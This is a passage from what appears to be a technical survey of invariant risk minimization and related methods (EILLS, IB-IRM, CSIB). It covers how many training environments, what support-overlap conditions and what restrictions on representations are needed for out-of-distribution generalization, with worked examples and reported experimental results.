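The proof considers each group of inputs that a representation might merge. The average label in such a group either is the same for every θ or differs between almost any two values of θ. There are finitely many groups, so almost any two environments are enough to detect every group whose average label depends on θ. The two-bit model has four inputs and 15 possible groups. The earlier example with two invariant predictors has nine inputs and 511 groups, which Kamath and colleagues checked by computer. The average label does not depend on θ in 37 of them, and it is nonzero in only six of those. Each of the six groups is defined by X₁ alone or by X₂ alone.

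Unlike in the Gaussian model, the number of environments needed here does not depend on the number of spurious features. However, this holds only if the averages are known exactly. An input with a thousand possible values has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 groups, and many unstable ones will have nearly the same average label in both environments. With limited data, nobody could distinguish these from the stable groups.

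In one example in the previous section, colour passed the invariance test because it was equally unreliable in both training environments. If error rates can vary freely, such a match has measure zero, so the words "almost any" in the theorem allow it as an exception. In practice, the match may have a cause, such as the same person colouring the images in both environments.

### What goes wrong without the analytic assumption

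If the probabilities are merely continuous in θ, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. Kamath and colleagues show this with another version of the two-bit model, in which θ runs from 0 to 1:

| Range of θ | Shape disagrees with the label | Colour disagrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 (training) | 10% | rises from 0% to 30% |
| 0.25 to 1 (unseen) | rises from 10% to 100% | 30% |

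Suppose the training data include every environment with θ below 0.25. The predictor 0.8X₁, which uses only shape, is invariant across all of them. Above 0.25, shape becomes less reliable as θ increases, and at θ = 0.75 it does not match the label 70% of the time. Both error rates are continuous, but each has a kink at 0.25, which an analytic function cannot have.

The analytic assumption guarantees that a relation that stays fixed throughout a range of training environments also stays fixed outside that range. The training data cannot confirm this assumption, because the training distributions would be the same even if the relation changed outside the range.

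The result for two environments covers only exact IRM. The proof requires a set of training environments with positive measure, and therefore infinitely many, both for the linear form that IRMv1 approximates and for exact IRM when the input can take infinitely many values. Kamath and colleagues leave open whether a finite number could ever suffice in the second case. The Gaussian example shows that two environments are not always enough. Its probabilities vary analytically with the means, yet for almost any pair of means in two dimensions, a combination like W is invariant across the training environments but not in other environments.

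### Two environments with observed variables

The list of candidates is also finite when researchers observe the relevant variables directly, even if those variables are continuous. With p variables there are 2ᵖ subsets, and combinations like W are not separate candidates. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions that two or more environments must then satisfy.

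In their model, the label is a linear function of an unknown subset of important variables, plus noise. The noise has mean zero given those variables, but it may be correlated with the other variables, and its distribution may change between environments. They call a variable spurious if its product with the noise, averaged over all the training environments, is not zero. Their identification condition requires that, for every subset containing a spurious variable, the least-squares regression of the label on that subset has different coefficients in at least two environments.

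The three-variable model from the first section meets this condition with its two environments. Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives X₂ a weight of 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other, and the first section showed that its weight also changes when regressing on both variables. No subset containing X₂ is stable, so the data identify X₁, whereas invariant causal prediction returned nothing.

The condition also shows that mixing raises the number of environments needed in the Gaussian example from two to three. If researchers could measure A and B separately, the best weights on the pair would be (0.5, 0) in one environment and (0, 0.5) in the other. Every subset containing A or B would fail, so two environments would be enough. With a mixed input, researchers do not know which combinations are A and B, so they must also consider W, which requires a third environment.

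Fan and colleagues describe their condition as close to the weakest possible. If the data are Gaussian and the condition fails, some subset with a spurious variable has a regression that is just as stable as the true one, and stability cannot decide between them. Two very different environments can fail in this way. Suppose X₁ has variance 0.5 and

Y = X₁ + noise with variance 0.5

X₂ = sₑ·Y + noise with variance 1

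where only sₑ changes between environments. The weight in a regression of Y on X₂ alone is sₑ/(sₑ² + 1). With sₑ = 2 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, it is 0.4 in both. The training error does not break the tie, because the mean squared error of X₂ is 0.2 and 0.8, which averages to 0.5, the same as for X₁. A researcher who knew that the noise variance was the same in both environments could rule out X₂, but that would be an additional assumption. If the second value of sₑ were 1 instead of 0.5, the weights would be 0.4 and 0.5, and the condition would hold. In this example it fails only if the two values of sₑ are equal or their product is 1.

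The environments need not differ in how the label affects the spurious variable. In another example from the same paper, only the variance of the label's noise changes, and two environments are still enough unless the coefficients happen to cancel.

To find the important variables, Fan and colleagues choose the weights β that minimise

R(β) + λ · Σⱼ Σₑ (E[(Y − β·X)Xⱼ])²

Here R(β) is the average squared error over the environments, λ is the weight of the penalty, and the first sum covers only the selected variables, which are those with non-zero coefficients. The penalty is zero if the prediction error is uncorrelated with every selected variable in every environment. IRMv1 with squared loss checks only whether the error is uncorrelated with the prediction, which is how errors could cancel in the two-bit model. Checking each variable separately prevents this.

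Under the identification condition, the true weights are the only minimum once λ is large enough. The λ required depends on how large the average bias from the spurious variables is relative to how much that bias varies between environments. In the cow example, a moderate penalty should be enough if the background matches the animal 90% of the time in one environment and 60% in the other. If the figures are 90% and 89%, the penalty must be much larger and the method needs more data.

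Fan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with two environments and 12 variables, of which three caused the label and three were spurious. With 200 examples per environment, the squared error of the estimated weights was about 0.1. For ordinary regression on the pooled data, it stayed near 4 however many examples they used. Invariant causal prediction still missed causes with 1,000 examples per environment. IRM's estimates differed only slightly from those of the pooled regression, even though they chose its penalty weight using the true answer. The new method needs few environments but a lot of computation, because the time for an exact search grows exponentially with the number of variables. For a problem with 70 variables, they used an approximation based on gradient descent.

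## Support overlap, and why invariance alone is not enough for classification

IRM's guarantee for linear regression holds whatever feature values an unseen environment contains. A guarantee for classification has to limit those values, because a class label only shows which side of a boundary a point is on, and many boundaries can put every training point on the correct side. Adding training environments does not help if they all leave the same gap between the classes. Ahuja and colleagues work out which assumptions about the range of the features are needed, and what a learner needs besides invariance.

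### Three kinds of overlap

Their linear classification model, familiar from the section on label noise, has two equations:

Y = 1 if w*·Z₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise; noise then flips Y with probability q < 1/2

X = S(Z₁, Z₂)

The unit vector w* defines the true boundary, the set of points where w*·Z₁ = 0. The invariant features Z₁ are fully informative, and the mixing function S is an invertible matrix. An environment may change the distribution of Z₁ and Z₂ in any way, but w*, q and S stay the same.

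A classifier with the true boundary is wrong with probability q in every environment, and no classifier can do better. If a classifier disagrees with it at even one possible input, an environment could consist entirely of that input, and the error there would be 1 − q. To minimise worst-case error, a learner must therefore get the label right at every point that can occur. Three assumptions limit which points these are:

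- Invariant overlap: every value of Z₁ in an unseen environment also occurs in at least one training environment.
- Spurious overlap: the same holds for every value of Z₂.
- Joint overlap: the same holds for every combination of Z₁ and Z₂.

The assumptions concern which values occur, not how often. Joint overlap implies the other two, but they do not imply joint overlap. For example, if every training cow stands on grass and every training camel on sand, a cow on sand has a shape and a background that both appeared in training, but never together. The Gaussian features of the previous section have positive density everywhere, so joint overlap held there.

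### Why the training data leave the boundary open

The impossibility theorem of Ahuja and colleagues assumes that the invariant features in the training data are bounded and strictly separable, meaning that every training point is at least some fixed distance from the true boundary. If unseen environments may contain any values of Z₁, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the minimum error q.

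A small example with two invariant features shows why. Suppose the training points are ±(1, t), with t anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and compare the linear classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (1, 1), which assign label 1 when the score is positive.

| Point | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), in training | 1 | 1.5 |
| (1, −0.5), in training | 1 | 0.5 |
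| (−1, 0.5), in training | −1 | −0.5 |
| (0.2, −1), unseen | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The two boundaries agree on every training point but disagree at (0.2, −1). Any weights (1, s) with s between −2 and 2 classify all the training points correctly. If one of these boundaries is the true one and the learner picks another, the learner's classifier would be wrong on almost every example from an environment concentrated near a point where the two disagree.

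This example has no spurious features. Even a learner who knew exactly which features were invariant would face the same difficulty, so an invariant decision boundary does not guarantee low worst-case risk.

The general proof tilts the true boundary slightly by adding to w* a vector γ that points in another direction. The length of γ is at most c/(2M), where c is the smallest distance between a training point and the boundary, and M is the greatest length of any training point. This changes the score of a training point z by |γ·z|, which is at most c/2, so no score changes sign. Infinitely many tilted boundaries therefore fit the training data equally well, and any two of them disagree somewhere. Whichever one the algorithm returns will be wrong somewhere if the true boundary is one of the others. In the example, c = 1 and M is about 1.12, so the proof allows tilts of up to 0.45, although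 the actual limit is 2.

The argument does not depend on the number of environments or the amount of data. It requires at least two invariant dimensions, since with only one there is no other direction in which to tilt. It also requires the gap, because if training points filled the space on both sides right up to the boundary, any tilt would misclassify some of them. Ahuja and colleagues extend the result to partially informative features and to more than two classes.

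### A weaker condition than overlap

Invariant overlap excludes some environments in which the training data would still determine the correct labels. In the example, the point (10, 4) lies far outside the training range, but its score is 10 + 4s, which is positive for every s between −2 and 2, so all the boundaries that fit the training data agree on its label. The same is true of any point whose second coordinate is at most half the size of its first.

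Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, therefore propose a weaker condition. Every linear classifier of the invariant features with the lowest possible training error must also have the lowest possible error in each unseen environment. Invariant overlap implies this condition when the features are separable, but the condition can also hold without overlap. Its drawback is that it depends on the labels in unseen environments, while overlap involves only the features.

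Recent work still assumes overlap. Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, classify graphs such as molecules by the part that causes the label. They assume that a classifier can handle this part if it lies within the training support, and that otherwise no classifier can be expected to do well without further assumptions. They also conclude, in one theorem, that the causal part will stay within the training support, or close to it, in any new environment. Being a cause does not ensure this, since a new molecule may contain a functional group that never appeared in training.

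### Why linear regression escapes

A numerical label carries more information than a class. If the label in the example were the score itself, one exact label at the point (1, 0.5) would distinguish the weights (1, 0), which give 1, from the weights (1, 1), which give 1.5. Two linear functions that agree at training points in enough different directions agree everywhere. Labels with random noise also work, because averaging many of them recovers the score. In the classification model, averaging recovers only the flip rate, which is the same at every distance from the boundary.

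Ahuja and colleagues check that IRM's regression theorem does not indirectly restrict the range of the features. Its condition on the environments, linear general position, involves only averages such as E[XXᵀ], and they show how to construct bounded features whose averages satisfy it. IRM can therefore learn from training data in a small region and predict correctly far outside it.

This works only because the theorem assumes a linear relation. Suppose the label equals the first coordinate when the second is between −0.5 and 0.5, but outside this range the label also increases by 100 for each unit increase in the second coordinate. The training data would be the same as for a linear relation, but the correct prediction at (0.2, −1) would be −49.8 instead of 0.2.

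*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) determines what a researcher must assume to predict outside the training range. In its model, Y = f(X) + noise, where f is the causal function and a hidden variable may influence both X and the noise. Unseen environments arise from interventions on X, which the researcher observes directly. The paper assumes that the training data determine f within the training range, and that either every intervention leaves the hidden variable's influence on X unchanged or at least one intervention removes it.

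| Assumption about f | New values of X within the training range | New values of X outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Its values in the training range fix it everywhere, as for a linear function | Guarantee | Guarantee |
| Its slope is never steeper than K | Guarantee | Approximate guarantee near the range |
| It is continuous | Guarantee | No guarantee |

In the last case, the excess worst-case error can be arbitrarily large, because a continuous function can take any value at inputs outside the range.

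The approximate guarantee has a simple form when every intervention removes the hidden variable's influence. Let δ be the greatest distance from a new value of X to the nearest training value. The true function and a learned one that matches it on the training values can each change by at most Kδ over this distance, so they differ by at most 2Kδ at the new value. The excess squared error is therefore at most 4K²δ². With K = 2, this bound is 0.16 at a distance of 0.1 and 16 at a distance of 1.

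Christiansen and colleagues also propose a compromise, in which f may be any smooth curve within the training range but continues as a straight line outside it. Their estimation method, NILE, relies on this assumption, which is untestable from the training data. They regard data augmentation as another way to handle the problem, since altered copies of the inputs widen the training range.

### Infinitely many classifiers without training errors

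Even if the invariant features stay within their training range, the spurious features can cause failures. Ahuja and colleagues show this with an example that has two binary features, here called shape and background, with values 1 and −1. Shape is equally likely to take either value and determines the label completely. Background agrees with shape with probability pₑ, which is more than one half and varies between training environments. The classifier computes a score and predicts its sign:

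score = w₁·shape + w₂·background

The prediction is right for all four combinations of shape and background exactly when w₁ > |w₂|. The weights (1, 0) satisfy this, and so do (1, 0.9) and infinitely many others. Each of these classifiers has zero error in every training environment, whatever the values of pₑ. When the loss counts errors, they all satisfy the IRM constraint too, because zero is the lowest possible error. Adding more environments of this kind, even infinitely many, would not exclude any of them.

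Whether this matters depends on the background values in the unseen environment. If background still takes only the values 1 and −1, all these classifiers remain perfect, even if background differs from shape in 90% of inputs. If background can take the value −2, a classifier with weights (1, 0.9) gives an input with shape 1 a score of −0.8 and mislabels it. Only classifiers with w₂ = 0 label inputs correctly for every possible background value.

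The general theorem assumes the linear classification model, invariant overlap, strict separability and bounded training features. It has two parts:

- With joint overlap, ERM and IRM both reach the minimum worst-case error. Some of their solutions use spurious features, but this does no harm.
- If the spurious features can take arbitrary new values, ERM and IRM both fail, and no classifier that uses spurious features reaches the minimum.

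The first part holds because a classifier with minimum training error agrees with the true boundary at every training point, and under joint overlap, unseen environments contain no other points. For the second part, the tilting argument applies again. A small enough nonzero weight on the spurious features Z₂ changes no predicted label in training, so both ERM and IRM have solutions with such a weight. A large enough value of Z₂ then reverses these classifiers' predictions.

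The two separate overlaps cannot replace joint overlap. If background always agreed with shape in training, a classifier that used only the background would make no training errors but would be wrong on every input where background and shape disagree.

"Fail" here means that the set of solutions includes bad classifiers. It does not mean that a computer will find one of them.

### Which of these classifiers ordinary training finds

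In the binary example, gradient descent does approach the right classifier. Let p be the average of pₑ over the training environments. Let a = w₁ + w₂, which is the size of the score when shape and background agree, and b = w₁ − w₂, its size when they disagree. With an exponential loss, ordinary training minimises

p·e⁻ᵃ + (1 − p)·e⁻ᵇ

If both weights start at zero, then after training time t, a = ln(1 + 2pt) and b = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t). With p = 0.9, the weight on background approaches about 1.1, while the weight on shape keeps growing logarithmically. The ratio of the background weight to the shape weight falls only from 0.17 at t = 1,000 to 0.08 at t = 1,000,000.

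Longer training does not always lead to this success. On separable data, gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the one farthest from its nearest training point. That distance depends on how the mixing function combines the features. Suppose the learner observes shape + 0.5·background and 0.1·background. The boundary with the widest margin then has a score proportional to shape + 0.48·background, so even unlimited training would leave a large weight on the background. Ahuja and colleagues likewise warn that a wide margin offers no protection in general when the features are mixed and the labels are noisy.

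### Choosing the representation with the lowest entropy

Their remedy is to choose, among the accurate invariant predictors, the one that keeps the least information about the input. This idea comes from the information bottleneck principle, which is to compress the input as far as possible while preserving what is relevant to the label. When the representation is a fixed function of the input, the information it keeps equals its entropy, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to record its value.

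In the binary example with pₑ = 0.9, the entropies are:

| Features kept | Entropy | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 bit | 0% |
| Background | 1 bit | 10% |
| Shape and background | 1.47 bits | 0% |

Keeping both shape and background gives a representation with 0.47 bits more entropy than shape alone, which is the uncertainty about whether background agrees with shape. Shape alone has the lowest entropy among the representations that allow zero error.

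The formal method, IB-IRM, applies this to the score that the classifier computes before it assigns a label:

minimise over Φ and w: the sum over training environments of the entropy of w∘Φ(Xᵉ)

subject to: the average risk is at most r, and w is optimal on top of Φ in every training environment

Without the invariance constraint, the method is called IB-ERM. The entropy must be computed on the score, because the final label has an entropy of 1 bit for every zero-error classifier. The weights (1, 0.9) give four different scores, ±1.9 and ±0.1, while (1, 0) gives only two.

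Entropy is hard to minimise directly, so Ahuja and colleagues add a multiple γ of the score's variance to the IRMv1 objective. The justification is that a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any continuous variable with a given variance, so reducing the variance lowers an upper bound on the entropy. But lower variance does not always mean lower entropy, since halving all the weights divides the variance by four without changing any predicted label or the entropy of a discrete score.

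In the binary example, the variance penalty nevertheless has exactly the desired effect. The variance of the score is p·a² + (1 − p)·b², so IB-ERM minimises

p·(e⁻ᵃ + γa²) + (1 − p)·(e⁻ᵇ + γb²)

The two brackets have the same form, so the same number minimises both. At the minimum, a = b, so w₂ = 0. Both the loss and the variance depend only on the score, so an invertible mixing matrix would not change this solution, although it can change the widest-margin boundary.

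The penalty also makes training reduce its reliance on the background faster. For p = 0.9 and γ = 0.58, Ahuja and colleagues calculate that by the time IB-ERM has reduced the ratio of the background weight to the shape weight to 0.001, the ratio under ordinary training is still at least 0.09.

### What the bottleneck theorem guarantees

The theorem about the bottleneck covers classification with fully informative features and regression with partially informative ones.

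| | Classification, fully informative features | Linear regression, partially informative features |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Fails | Fails |
| IRM | Fails | Succeeds |
| IB-ERM | Succeeds | Fails |
| IB-IRM | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The classification result assumes invariant overlap and strict separability, but the spurious features may take any values in unseen environments. In exchange, it assumes a particular relation between the features in training:

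Z₂ = A·Z₁ + W

Here A is a fixed matrix, and W is bounded, zero-mean noise independent of Z₁, so the spurious features are noisy copies of the invariant ones. The risk limit r equals the flip rate q.

To see why the method works, let Φ₁ and Φ₂ be the weights that the score places on Z₁ and Z₂. Substituting for Z₂ gives

score = (Φ₁ + Φ₂A)·Z₁ + Φ₂·W

W has mean zero, so it sometimes raises the score and sometimes lowers it. The score of a classifier with error q must stay on the correct side of the boundary in both cases, so deleting the last term changes none of the classifier's labels. Deleting it also lowers the entropy, because adding independent noise to a quantity always raises its entropy. The lowest-entropy solution therefore has Φ₂ = 0 and ignores the spurious features. Invariant overlap then ensures that its labels remain correct in unseen environments.

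For regression, the theorem requires more than 2d environments in linear general position, where d is the number of input dimensions. The only invariant predictors are then the correct one and the one that always returns zero, and a suitable limit on risk excludes the zero predictor. Adding the bottleneck neither helps nor hurts in this case.

Compression alone can select the wrong feature when the invariant features are only partially informative. In another example from Ahuja and colleagues, two invariant bits are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label indicates whether they differ, except when it is randomly flipped. A spurious bit copies the label, after any flip, with an error rate that varies between environments. Suppose the label is flipped 25% of the time, and the copying error is 10% in one training environment and 20% in the other.

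| Features kept | Entropy | Average training error |
|---|---|---|
| The two invariant bits | 2 bits | 25% |
| The spurious bit | 1 bit | 15% |

The spurious bit needs less information than the two invariant bits and gives a lower error. Recording only whether the two invariant bits differ would also take just one bit, but the error would still be higher than with the spurious bit. Invariance can rule out the spurious bit, as it rules out colour in Colored MNIST, if the loss depends on the predicted probabilities and not only on the number of errors.

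Some problems need both invariance and the entropy criterion. Suppose one spurious bit copies the noisy label with an error rate that varies across environments, and another copies the clean invariant feature. Invariance rules out the first bit but allows the second, which the entropy criterion then removes.

### Linear tests and images

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) presents six small artificial problems for testing such methods. None of the first three methods tested passed all six. Ahuja and colleagues then tested their own methods on the same problems.

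One problem is a linear version of the cows and camels example. The animal determines the label, but its features are a hundred times smaller than the background's. In the first three environments, the background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of examples. Another follows the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, where the invariant features are only partly informative. The figures are classification errors, and random guessing would give 0.50.

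| Problem and number of environments | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels, 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cows and camels, 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian, 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Gaussian, 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

With three environments, the cow-and-camel results match the theorem closely. With six, IB-ERM still succeeds but IB-IRM does little better than guessing, although the theorem covers both methods. On the Gaussian problem, every method is near chance with three environments. A model trained with the spurious correlations removed has an error of 0.01, so the invariant features contain enough information to classify accurately. IRM improves with six environments, which is consistent with the threshold in the previous section.

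Ahuja and colleagues also tested the methods on images. They changed the covariate-shift version of Colored MNIST to ten classes, each with its own colour, and coloured the test images at random. This is another reason their results differ from those of the 2020 paper, which used two classes. Terra Incognita contains the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues, with one camera location held out for testing. The COCO task places objects on coloured backgrounds and tests on colours that do not occur in training.

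| Test accuracy | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten coloured digits, clean labels | 60.3% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Original Colored MNIST | 16.8% | 67.0% | 50.2% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8% | 54.6% | 56.4% | 54.1% |
| COCO | 22.7% | 18.5% | 31.7% | 25.1% |

As the theory predicts, the bottleneck helps most on tasks in which people's labels depend only on the object, but it is far from solving them. On the ten coloured digits, it closed only about 30% of the gap to the 99.0% accuracy of a network trained on images whose colours were unrelated to the labels. The Terra Incognita results come from three runs, and IB-ERM's advantage over ERM is not much larger than the variation between runs.

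The figures for the original Colored MNIST depend on settings chosen with data from the test environment. When Ahuja and colleagues chose the settings using only the training environments, all four methods scored between 16% and 20%. On the ten coloured digits, choosing the settings this way made little difference.

They recommend IB-IRM when nobody knows whether the invariant features are fully informative, because it is the only method that succeeds in both cases of the theorem. Their experiments support this less clearly, since IB-IRM fell well behind IB-ERM on COCO and on cows and camels with six environments. They suggest better tuning would help on COCO.

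### When the spurious feature is simpler

The bottleneck works in the theorem because the spurious features are noisier than the invariant ones. Deng and Jia give two examples of the reverse case, where the invariant features are noisier. Neither example has label noise, and the sign of Z₁ determines the label in both.

In one example, the invariant feature is a noisy copy of the spurious one, Z₁ = Z₂ ± 1. Z₂ is always −2 in one training environment, where Z₁ is −3 or −1, and always 2 in the other, where Z₁ is 1 or 3. Z₂ predicts the label perfectly. It is also constant within each environment, so its entropy is zero, while the entropy of Z₁ is 1 bit. IB-IRM therefore selects Z₂. In a test environment where Z₂ = 1 and the noise is ±2, Z₁ is −1 or 3, and the classifier is wrong half the time.

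In the other example, Z₁ is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4, so its entropy is 2.58 bits. The label determines Z₂, which is ±1 in one training environment and ±0.5 in the other. Z₂ again predicts the label perfectly, and its entropy is only 1 bit. In the test environment, Z₂ is ±1 with the signs reversed, so the classifier is wrong every time. Every test value of Z₁ and Z₂ occurred in training, but none of the test combinations did. The entropy comparison depends on the representation being linear. A representation that recorded only the sign of Z₁ would also need 1 bit, and the bottleneck would then not favour either feature.

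Deng and Jia prove that ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail if the spurious features can separate the classes in the pooled training data and have lower entropy than the invariant features in every training environment. They argue that separation by spurious features is common in high-dimensional data such as images. When the label determines the spurious features, this separation is likely if the number of environments is less than half the number of spurious dimensions.

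The CSIB method requires a few additional labels. It first trains a classifier with the bottleneck and separates the part of the input that the classifier uses from the part it ignores. It then makes two copies of one example, setting the used part to a very large negative value in one and a very large positive value in the other. A person labels both copies. If the labels are the same, the used part cannot be causal, so the method removes it and starts again. If they differ, the method keeps the classifier.

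Deng and Jia prove that this works for all three relations between the features, provided that their weaker version of overlap holds. When the spurious features generate the invariant ones, the spurious features must also separate the classes in training. A single training environment is enough. This is consistent with the limits on what can be learned from environments, because the person's answers supply causal information that the training data lack. The method requires altered inputs that a person can still recognise, which are easier to produce in a linear model than in a photograph.

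They compared the methods on artificial data with three training environments:

| Classification error | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background always matches the animal | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Spurious features generate the invariant ones | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Label generates the spurious features | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

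The bottleneck halves the error on cows and camels, whereas it eliminated the error in the earlier test, where some training animals appeared on the other background. When the label generates the spurious features, the bottleneck raises the error from 0.18 to 0.50. The invariant features have a much wider margin in these data, so ordinary training relies on them more, while the bottleneck favours the simpler spurious features. CSIB has the lowest error, or ties for it, in all three rows. Deng and Jia attribute its remaining errors to the use of variance in place of entropy.

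On the original version of Colored MNIST, with 10,000 images per environment, CSIB reached 60.0% accuracy, IB-IRM 43.8%, IRM 20.4%, and ERM and IB-ERM 9.9% each. Ahuja and colleagues had earlier obtained about 67% with both IRM and IB-IRM, but they used 25,000 images in each training environment and chose the settings using test data.

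## Nonlinear mixtures of latent features

Most of the guarantees for mixed features so far assume that the mixing function is linear, but in photographs it is not. An animal hides the ground behind it, so a picture of a cow on a beach is not the sum of a picture of a cow and a picture of a beach. Separating the cow from the beach requires a nonlinear representation, such as a neural network. Such a flexible representation can nearly satisfy an invariance condition in training and still use the spurious features in other environments.

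### Why counting environments stops working

A linear representation applies the same weights to every input. Each training environment adds an equation that those weights must satisfy, and with enough environments only the invariant solution remains. Arjovsky and colleagues considered extending this argument to nonlinear representations by assuming that each environment's zero-gradient condition removes one degree of freedom, but they could not formulate such an assumption and prove that it almost always holds.

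Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the idea itself is wrong. A nonlinear representation can treat the spurious features differently in each region of the feature space. The gradient in an environment is an average over that environment's inputs, so it hardly constrains the representation in regions where those inputs are rare. Adding environments constrains the representation only in the regions where their inputs fall.

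### A representation that changes away from the training data

Their proof keeps the Gaussian model from the section on training environments, in which the invariant features are Z₁ = Y·μ + noise and the spurious ones are Z₂ = Y·μₑ + noise. The mixing function can now be any function that has an inverse. Let k be the number of spurious dimensions, and let each spurious feature have variance 1 around its mean. The construction has three steps:

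1. Draw a ball of radius √(εk) around each training mean μₑ, and another around −μₑ for the opposite label. The number ε is any value above 1.
2. Let the representation return (Z₁, 0) when Z₂ lies inside one of the balls, and (Z₁, Z₂) when it lies outside all of them.
3. On top of this representation, use the weights that ERM would choose for all the features.

The predictor is identical to the best invariant one inside the balls, where the zeros cancel the weights on the spurious features, and identical to ERM's predictor outside them.

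In many dimensions, nearly all points from a Gaussian lie at a distance close to √k from its mean, so the balls contain almost all the training data. The share outside is at most

p = exp(−k · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

With ε = 2, this bound is 29% for 10 spurious dimensions and 0.0004% for 100. Only the inputs outside the balls contribute to the gradient, so the IRM penalty is at most of order p² times a factor that grows with k and the average squared length of the means μₑ.

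The penalty is small even compared with what the predictor gains by using the spurious features. On inputs outside the balls, ERM's predictor usually has a lower loss than the invariant one, which lowers the average loss by an amount proportional to p, while the penalty is proportional to p². So for any fixed penalty weight λ, the constructed predictor will often have a lower penalised loss than the invariant predictor once k is large. With limited data, the sample may contain no inputs outside the balls, and the two predictors are then indistinguishable on that sample.

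Suppose there are 100 spurious features and 1,000 training environments, far more than the 101 that the linear theorem requires. In each environment, the mean of each spurious feature for label 1 is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. One invariant feature, with mean 0.5·Y and variance 1, allows 69% accuracy on its own. A classifier trained in the ordinary way gives each spurious feature a weight of about 0.4 and labels almost every training example correctly.

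With ε = 2, the balls have a radius of 14.1, and a typical training point is about 10 away from its own mean. At most four examples in a million fall outside the balls, so the constructed predictor is right 69% of the time in training, the same as the invariant one. If a new environment is drawn in the same way but the sign of all its means is reversed, the nearest ball's centre is about 22 away from the new mean, and its edge is about 8 standard deviations away. Practically every new example falls outside the balls, and the constructed predictor gets nearly all of them wrong.

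### The conditions of the theorem

The general theorem needs the following conditions for this kind of failure:

- **Distance:** the spurious mean in the unseen environment is at least (√ε + δ)√k away from every μₑ and every −μₑ, for some δ > 0.
- **Similar training environments:** the weights that ERM gives the spurious features are at least moderately predictive in every training environment.
- **Strong reversal:** the new mean is a combination of the training means with their signs reversed, and it is large enough to outweigh both the invariant features and the random spread of the scores.

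Under the distance condition alone, the constructed predictor agrees with ERM's on all but a fraction q of the new examples, where q = 2m·exp(−δ²)/(δ√π) and m is the number of training environments. When all three conditions hold, the error is above 0.975 − q, because the average score is on the wrong side of the boundary by at least two standard deviations. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to related methods such as V-REx.

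The formula for q gives a very loose upper bound. In the example, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing, although the true share is close to zero. The proof assumes that the new examples are spread √k times more widely along the line between two means than they are.

The distance condition also limits the theorem to failures on feature values that are rare in training, as in the previous section's examples without support overlap. Suppose instead that the unseen environment exactly reverses one of the training environments, so that examples with label 1 have the spurious features that examples with label −1 had in training. These features fall inside an existing ball, where the constructed predictor ignores them, so it is still right 69% of the time, while ERM's predictor is almost always wrong. Colored MNIST has this kind of reversal, because its test images contain only colours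 that also occur in training.

The theorem proves that a bad predictor with a tiny penalty exists. This predictor slightly violates the exact IRM constraint, and the theorem does not prove that training will find it.

### What would block the construction

Restricting the representation can rule out this predictor. A linear representation cannot ignore a feature in one region and use it in another, even if the mixing function is also linear. But when the mixing function is nonlinear, a linear representation usually cannot separate the features.

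Requiring the representation to be continuous is too weak. The influence of the spurious features could rise gradually between the balls and the new environment, instead of switching at the edge of a ball. The predictor would then be continuous and would match the invariant predictor in training at least as well as before. A useful restriction has to tie the representation's behaviour far from the training data to its behaviour near them.

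This is consistent with Toyota and Fukumizu's positive result for continuous representations, because that result requires exact invariance and the constructed predictor is only approximately invariant.

The other remedy is to cover the space of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that this would work, but argue that ERM could then be expected to do just as well. Their argument holds if the training environments cover every relation between the spurious features and the label, but if they cover only the values of the spurious features, ERM can still fail when that relation reverses, as it does in Colored MNIST.

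Even covering the values is rarely practical when there are many dimensions. In the example, a random input from a reversed environment has a less than one in 10¹⁵ chance of falling inside a given training environment's balls, so covering most such inputs would take more than 10¹⁵ environments.

### Recovering the latent features first

Another approach recovers the latent features before deciding which to use. The recovered features must explain the whole input, not only the label. This requirement rules out representations that drop some features in one region and keep them in another.

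Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that latent features cannot be recovered without further assumptions. For example, two features might be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating each point around the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin gives new coordinates that are also independent Gaussians with the same mean and variance, but each one mixes both original features. Data from one environment therefore cannot distinguish the true pair from the rotated one. If the first feature's variance rises to 4 in a second environment, the original features stay independent but the rotated ones do not, which can reveal the true pair.

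Some ambiguity always remains. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines two levels of recovery, and rescaling is a special case of the first:

- **Up to permutation and componentwise transformation:** each learned feature is an invertible function of exactly one true feature. Leg length might come out as the third feature and on a logarithmic scale.
- **Up to blocks:** the learner recovers whole groups of features, as in the earlier definition of block-identifiability, but the features within a group may stay mixed.

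### Identifying the latent features and then the causes

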